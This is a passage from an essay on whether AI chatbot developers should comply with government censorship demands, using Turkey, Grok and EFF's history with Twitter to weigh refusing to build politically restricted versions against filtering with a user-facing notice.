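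Deciding what counts as dangerous is difficult. Turkish courts have treated Grok posts about alleged fake diplomas as a matter of national security. If developers applied every government's definition worldwide, users everywhere would be subject to every country's bans.

This view therefore depends on a short list of harms that governments recognize even when they agree on little else. Weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material clearly belong on it. Sexualized images of real adults probably do too, though governments would argue about the details. Holocaust denial does not, because some democracies protect it.

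#### Companies should refuse to build political restrictions

EFF's experience supports this view. It accepted country-level withholding in 2012, but two years later it criticized Twitter for hiding political speech in Russia. Some people pointed out that users could easily get around the restriction, but EFF replied that weak censorship is still censorship.

The case for refusal is stronger for AI than for posts. Outsiders have more trouble detecting what a model leaves out, and a model's friendly, confident answers can also promote the government's position. A developer that has never built a politically restricted version can also tell a court that it has no such version to switch on.

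Refusal also makes responsibility clearer. EFF argued in 2015 that when companies censor for governments, the public blames the companies. If a developer refuses, the government has to block the chatbot itself, and everyone who uses it for work will notice.

The main objection is that the government may actually block the chatbot. People would lose help with homework and translation over a political dispute, and might switch to a domestic chatbot that the state controls more tightly. The threat may even be more credible than it was against X, because politicians campaign on X and would lose an audience by blocking it, but they have no audience on a chatbot.

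On the other hand, a chatbot is easier to replace than X, because a substitute for X wouldn't come with its users. People who lose access to a chatbot can download an open-weight model or use one that a local company runs, though the replacement may be less capable and may have restrictions of its own.

A company that refuses alone is also easier to pressure, as X found when Turkish officials told it that every other platform had complied. Human Rights Watch and its partners therefore urged companies to share information about government pressure and resist excessive demands together. Twenty-one organizations again called on platforms to resist Turkish orders in October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026). AI developers compete fiercely for government contracts, so a united refusal may be harder for them than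 for social networks.

A developer unwilling to accept the consequences of refusing to comply can still choose a filter with a notice rather than a national version trained to please the government. With the notice, a user in Ankara who asks about the missing exam would at least learn that the law forbids an answer.
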